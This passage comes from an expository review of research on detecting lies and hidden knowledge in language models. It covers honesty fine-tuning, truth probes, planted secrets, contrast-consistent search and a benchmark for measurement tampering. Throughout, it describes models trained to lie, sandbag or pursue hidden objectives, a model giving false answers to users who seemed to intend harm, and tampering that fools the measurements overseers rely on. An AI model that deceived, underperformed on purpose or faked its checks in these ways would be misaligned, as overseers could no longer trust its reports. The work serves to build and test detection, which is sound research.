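On average, the models were honest on 27% of the test questions. Fine-tuning them on honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated code, instructions or web text helped clearly less, so the improvement didn't come just from disturbing the training that had made the models lie. The best combination reached about 80% or more in three settings but did much worse on the hidden objective.

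For lie detection, Wang and colleagues asked each model whether a transcript of its own earlier answer contained false statements. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and using the honesty-trained model as the judge raised it to 0.88. They also trained linear probes on true and false statements, but dropped them after they performed poorly on role-playing and the hidden objective.

Differences in the training examples probably explain why probes succeeded on quirky models but failed here. Mallen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same task, changing only the name and the difficulty, whereas Wang and colleagues needed a probe trained on general facts to recognise lies about a model's own goals. Probes trained on a single kind of example also transferred poorly in Checkervarty's and Liu and colleagues' experiments, so a failure here doesn't mean that the activations lacked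 the information. Wang and colleagues also warn that some of the methods might do better with more development.

Simply asking may have scored high partly because the researchers had trained three of the models to lie or underperform in particular situations, but not to keep up the lie when someone later quoted it back to them. This kind of questioning could fail against a model that defended its lies consistently, which is where probes would be most useful.

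In the same report, Wang and colleagues write that probing and steering have already been useful in audits of the most capable models, and that their honesty fine-tuning resembles practices Anthropic already uses. Most of their lie detectors flagged around 5% of replies to ordinary requests, and some of the flagged replies did contain errors. They think such detectors could plausibly help search large collections of past conversations, but they aren't confident of it.

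### What planting a secret changes

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can compare that model with a copy that differs only in the secret. If a method works on the model with the secret and fails on the copy, as in the sleeper-agent and gender experiments, general features of language models can't explain the result. Researchers can't make this comparison for ordinary knowledge, because they have no otherwise identical model that lacks only one fact, such as the capital of Ecuador.

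Planting a secret in a model can also make the secret unusually easy to read from the activations. In an earlier draft of their second study, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the Taboo and gender models only on examples connected with the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret in general, and methods that read them looked unrealistically effective on Taboo. The advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Results from other narrowly fine-tuned models may be inflated in the same way if their training lacked such a mixture.

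The training method also affects how much knowledge a probe can recover. When Mallen and colleagues planted Bob's errors by training all of each model's weights, their best probe recovered 69% of the gap in the hardest test, compared with 76% when the same models were trained with LoRA. The difference is modest, but it suggests that LoRA's small corrections leave the original representation of the truth more intact.

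Quirky models are also limited as a test because their training included correct answers for Alice, as well as wrong ones for Bob, on the same tasks that the probes were later tested on. Some of the signal that separates true from false may therefore have come from that training rather than from what the model already knew. In a real case, no one would have the correct labels for hard questions needed to strengthen the signal this way.

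Each secret in these experiments also comes from a single, recent round of fine-tuning and fits in a word, a rule or an instruction. Ordinary training is much longer and has several stages, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets learned this way may be spread more widely through the model and be harder to extract. If they are right, extracting a planted secret is only weak evidence that a method would work on ordinary knowledge. A method that fails to extract one gives reason for doubt, provided that the model had to use the secret when the researchers looked for it.

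### Knowledge that nobody planted

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models had learned in ordinary training but didn't express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method S ranks the possible answers to a question q. Take every pair made of one correct answer a and one plausible wrong answer a′. The degree of knowledge is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

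K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) / (number of pairs)

If K is 1, the score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score uses its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

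| How the answers are scored | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both correct answers, even though the probe ranked them first. K, like AUROC, measures only the ranking.

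Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, book authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probes on separate questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, so that the activations were likely to contain the information the labels described.

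The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external score always came from prompting the model to check an answer, so the models could identify correct answers that they were unlikely to write, and the probe could identify even more.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where no other wording of the correct answer had appeared either and the model's probability of writing it was below 1%. But this knowledge is hard to use if the correct answer is never among the candidates. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would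 have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

This is better evidence of factual knowledge than success at classifying single answers, which a probe may achieve by detecting that the model is unsure. Uncertainty about the question as a whole can't explain why one answer ranks above another. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because the probe learned from labelled examples while the external scores came from the model without further training. Fine-tuning the model to check answers might close some of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues also tried only three external scores, although their definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score.

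These models failed to produce the correct answers but had no reason to avoid them, so they weren't concealing anything. The closest case to natural concealment in these experiments is when Claude answered wrongly because the user seemed to want to do harm. Wang and colleagues hadn't trained it to do this, and they kept only questions that it answered correctly when asked neutrally, so both the knowledge and the false answers came from its ordinary training. However, they had to force its reply to begin with an opening bracket, because otherwise it often refused to answer.

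In a version of this setting with Claude Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues found a single SAE feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" and used it to build a lie detector with perfect accuracy. This result fits the assumption behind the few-neuron estimate, that one entry in a list of learned features separates true from false. But the feature applies to only one question format, and the researchers found it by tailoring their search to this setting, which they had not allowed for the other detectors they compared.

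## Can more data separate what the model knows from what a person would believe?

More data can't separate what the model knows from what a person would believe if the person's belief is correct in every labelled case. A direct translator, which reports the model's view, and a human simulator, which reports an observer's, then fit the labels equally well. Researchers who plant a secret in a model know the right answers, but the owner of the diamond can label only the episodes that people understand, where their beliefs are usually right. Separating the two depends on how many labelled cases have a true answer that differs from the person's belief, and on whether those labels are correct.

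### Counting the cases that tell them apart

Suppose truth and belief differ in a share p of the cases a researcher samples, and every label is correct. If the cases are independent, the chance that m labels include no such case is

(1 − p)^m

| Share of cases where truth and belief differ | Chance that 300 labels include none | Chance that 3,800 labels include none | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one |
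|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2.2% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 68% | about 30,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

The estimate of 3,800 labels for ten neurons is consistent with this because it allows an error rate of 5%. If p is 0.1%, the human simulator's error rate is well below 5%, but the concealed theft may be one of the cases it gets wrong.

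The last row describes a realistic possibility, because people choose to label cases they can judge confidently. If that confidence is justified, the selection removes the cases that would distinguish the two reporters.

In practice, one example where the truth differs from what a person would believe may not be enough. It rules out the simulator if the learner must fit every label. But a probe with a penalty on its weights can misclassify one example in 300 if fitting it would take large weights.

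### When the labels repeat the mistake

If the labellers also believe what an ordinary observer would believe, they will mislabel every case where that belief differs from the truth. At p = 1%, a set of 10,000 labels contains about 100 such cases, all of which count against the direct translator and none against the simulator. Even a set of 300 labels has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

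Now suppose that more careful inspection reveals the truth in 30 of the 100 cases. The simulator's answers then differ from 30 labels and the translator's from 70. Ten times as much data from the same labellers would raise these counts to 300 and 700, so training would favour the simulator more strongly. The translator matches more labels only if inspection corrects more than half of the cases. Spending effort on a few hundred of the most suspicious cases would therefore help more than spending the same effort on thousands of ordinary ones, provided that someone can tell which cases are suspicious.

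### Which feature does training pick when both fit?

An optimistic reply is that training will prefer the simpler feature, and that truth may be simpler than a prediction of someone's belief.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence for this view in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions first. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of the weaker model's mistakes but copy others. They do better if they first train on unlabelled text related to the task, which may make the relevant concept more prominent. Harris and colleagues argue that training favours errors that follow a simple rule, such as approving whatever agrees with the user, because learning the rule reduces the loss on many examples at once.

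For a linear probe, the simplest solution is the one with the smallest weights, and we can calculate which feature it favours. Let t be 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it isn't, and let b be 1 or −1 according to what a person would believe. Suppose an invented model represents both, but belief three times as strongly:

h = (t, 3b)

In every labelled case t = b, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 reproduce the labels. Among these, the weights with the smallest sum of squares are (0.1, 0.3), and the score is

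w · h = 0.1t + 0.9b

When a false image hides the theft, t is −1 and b is 1. The score is 0.8, so the probe wrongly classifies the diamond as present. A difference-of-means probe points in the same direction, and an L1 penalty would put all the weight on belief. If the model instead represented truth three times as strongly as belief, the score would be −0.8, which is correct. In either case, adding more labels with t = b would not change the result.

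Simplicity therefore helps only if truth is the more prominent feature in the activations. That could vary between models, subjects and prompts, so it has to be tested.

### Do easy cases generalise to hard ones?

Another reply is that a discriminator trained on easy cases will keep tracking the truth on hard ones. Experiments on the quirky models gave this some support, since probes trained on easy examples still worked fairly well on hard ones. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a closer imitation of the diamond problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023).

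Each example in Roger and colleagues' simplest dataset is a short Python program. A vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a protector and a robber each carry out several actions. Three measurements follow: the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code for the other two measurements so that they still indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all three measurements indicate a diamond and the diamond is there.

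The training data came in two parts:

- The trusted set had 5,000 programs built from 29 simple kinds of action, none of which can produce a fake positive. The measurements therefore always matched the truth.
- The untrusted set had 20,000 programs that could also use 76 more complicated kinds of action. About 10% were fake positives and 40% were real ones, but the methods received only the measurements, never the truth.

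In the trusted set, p is zero if "belief" means what the measurements indicate. Roger and colleagues graded each method by its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. A discriminator that predicted the measurements perfectly but nothing else would score 0.5, because all measurements are positive in both groups.

#### The methods

The two naive methods fine-tuned a whole model to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, one using only the trusted set and the other using both sets. A third method used the trusted set to train a probe on the activations of a model that had already learned to predict the measurements.

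The other methods were designed to make better use of the untrusted set. Probing for evidence of tampering looks for programs whose measurements contradict one another, such as when the hardness is right but the word "Diamond" is missing. Such a contradiction suggests that something interfered with the measurements, even if nobody knows what. The probe learns to separate these cases from the trusted set, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that faked every measurement. A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look stranger than real ones.

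Probing after concept erasure instead tries to remove the feature that a human simulator would use. It takes n, the direction of the difference between the mean activations of untrusted cases with all measurements positive and those of the other untrusted cases, scaled to length 1. It subtracts that direction from every activation vector:

h′ = h − (h · n)n

A new probe is then trained on the altered activations of the trusted set. Finally, exclusion fine-tuning trains the whole model but does not train the overall prediction on untrusted cases where every measurement was positive, because those measurements could be misleading.

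#### The results

On the diamond programs, four methods beat naive fine-tuning. The probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. They say in their results section that these methods fall well short of a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary table they rate them close to it.

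The results were worse on more varied material. In a second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that had to earn a certain profit, and judged what an auditor would find and whether the money was really there. Probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 on these stories, so they ranked fake positives above real ones. Probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect. Tampering probes also beat the naive methods on a dataset about properties of text. On a fourth dataset, about whether computer programs work correctly, no method beat the naive methods.

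Probing for evidence of tampering worked relatively well, which fits the calculation with p. The method added a different kind of example, in which people can see that something is wrong because the measurements disagree. Researchers can collect such examples only if attempts at tampering sometimes fail.

Even this method can learn what an observer would notice. In a variant of the stories, the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the probe stopped working. Roger and colleagues suggest it had learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had happened. When they trained a whole model on the same task without first teaching it to predict the measurements, some versions reached 0.90 to 0.95. Fine-tuning all the weights of the measurement predictor did about as badly as the probe. The number of trained weights mattered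 less here than what the model had learned beforehand.

The diamond results are also weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than they look. Replacing Python's keywords and symbols with random letters barely changed the scores, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the dataset rather than on what they already knew about code. The datasets were also fixed in advance, whereas a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

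### Doing without labels

If labels can contain people's mistakes, a researcher could try to find the truth without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method uses only the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

The method turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

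[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

| Probe's behaviour on a question whose answer is "yes" | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
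| Confidently gives the wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. When they began the prompt with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. CCS could evidently find something that the model's answers didn't reflect.

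The loss is the same if every answer is reversed, as the last row of the table shows, so CCS needs at least one bit of information about the right answers to choose between the two sets of answers. Burns and colleagues chose whichever set was more accurate on the test set.

#### Why consistency isn't enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. It is zero whenever p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, however arbitrary. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The loss is therefore zero for a rule that gives the answer a person would believe, and for one that depends on whether the question contains the letter z.

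The theorem shows that such probes satisfy the loss, but a linear probe might not be able to express them, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the probe's random starting weights, but many CCS probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Two other unsupervised methods also picked up the word.

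In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added an opinion, again randomly chosen, from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, but the researchers note that the probe might only be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion of the text in question out of the prompt. In the examples, Alice classified texts correctly except when the topic was a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given.

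Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. The calculation with p predicts this for the random words and opinions, since they disagree with the truth in half of the cases. Such a feature has only a 3% chance of fitting five correct labels. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on consistency, but they don't test a labelled probe in the hard case, where belief and truth always match.

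Farquhar and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann had reached a similar conclusion. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that the consistency of knowledge isn't enough to guarantee that a method identifies knowledge.

#### A short list of candidates

Burns replied to this objection that only a few features in a model may behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this reply but doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

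A long list of candidate features needn't require much data. Ten labelled cases could in principle pick one feature out of 1,000, if each case ruled out half of those remaining. Labels can rule out the beliefs of a superstitious person or a political group, because these differ from the truth in many cases that people can check. The beliefs of a careful, well-informed observer are harder to rule out, because they match the truth in every case such an observer can label. More of these labels wouldn't separate those beliefs from the truth, even if they were the only two candidates.

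### A stricter comparison in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both ideas, generalising from easy labels and searching without labels, on data meant to resemble real use. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

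In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by over ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense, which would fit the calculation for the linear probe.

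Another test used political claims checked by the website PolitiFact. Although the model was asked whether each claim was factually correct, almost every method's predictions matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles of many probes, built from the main directions in which the activations varied.

These ensembles are a practical version of the short list. Canavan and colleagues weighted 128 or 256 candidate directions, either by how well each agreed with the others or by how well it did on the easy labelled data. They also trained probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Both approaches helped with some distracting features, but neither was reliable.

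Training data with few examples of one class also hurt performance. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model separated harmless from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87, but that probe never used the unbalanced data, and it scored only 0.67 on the smaller model.

The methods also gave confident answers when there was no fact to know. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and statements about what politics ought to achieve, their scores varied almost as much for the political statements as for the mathematics. Anyone using such a probe on questions nobody can check could not tell from its scores that it had stopped tracking the truth.

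Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model's weights, so their results leave open whether a full-weight discriminator would do better. Their conclusions did not change when they tried a fix for CCS from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar pairs of texts and normalises each group separately to remove distracting features.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests the opposite situation, where the desired feature isn't prominent. Its method searches for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. The task was to choose the better of two poems, and the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The method did no better than guessing because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality, so one labelled pair would have helped more than any number of unlabelled ones.

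### Describing the judge

Harris and colleagues tried to make better use of imperfect labels by telling the model how reliable each one was. In evaluation-conditioned training, every training prompt describes the person or process that judged the answer. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal judge instead. They hoped the model would learn how judgements change with the judge and extend the pattern to a judge who makes no mistakes. This method trains the model's answers and doesn't use a probe.

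In their arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's proposed answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility, s. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used s = 0.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
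| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The improvement was uneven. Six of nine training runs learned to respond strongly to the description, and the other three remained about as likely to agree with the user as before.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles. Describing the slant during training and asking for an unbiased article afterwards raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. Before this training, the model scored 82.0% with the same request, so the method limited the damage from the slanted articles but didn't improve on the original model.

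The arithmetic experiment is easier than the diamond problem in one important way, because its training data contained cases that distinguished telling the truth from agreeing. Whenever s was below 1, telling the truth already earned more. In the diamond problem, if every available judge would be fooled by the false image, their judgements of the theft would all be the same even though the descriptions varied. The model would have to infer from other kinds of disagreement what an ideal judge would say. It might do so correctly, but these experiments don't show that it would.

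### Do truth probes carry over to new kinds of case?

Even when correct labels rule out human belief, many other features could still fit the labels. For example, a linear probe trained on facts and lies from Mistral-7B detected new lies and made-up answers, but it also gave false alarms when the model wrote fiction, wrote correct code or solved simple reasoning problems. It seemed to react to anything other than recalling a fact. Adding fiction to the training data as examples of honest text stopped the false alarms on fiction, but not on reasoning. As with coverage in Checkervarty's experiments, extra examples helped mainly with cases of the same kind.

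Tests from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how far truth probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but generally failed on other tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. This is a loose use of the term, since two random directions in an activation space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. The failed transfers are better evidence than the angles that probes depend on the task they were trained on.

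In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. So a truth probe can work on a new format, and in-domain labels aren't always the best training data.

The kind of dishonesty seems to matter as well as the subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on one of five types of truth also worked well on the others, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, where the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying did worse than chance on the five types of truth. Its AUROC was about 0.28, so it ranked false cases above true ones about 72% of the time.

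A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the activations contained a direction that worked for every type, but training on narrower data had failed to find it. This result is encouraging if someone can label every kind of lie in advance, but less reassuring for kinds that nobody can recognise, because the probe was trained on examples of each type it was tested on.

Training a model to be an assistant may make the problem worse. Probes transferred between sycophantic lies and the other types of falsehood much better in base models than in chat models, so this training appears to have moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods.

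Adding an instruction to the prompt can help with some of these failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one arithmetic task transferred only weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instructions. When the prompt told the model to assess whether the statement was true, the probes' average AUROC on those facts rose to 0.96. But the probes still failed on harder tasks, where the activations for true and false statements overlapped too much for the same directions to separate them.
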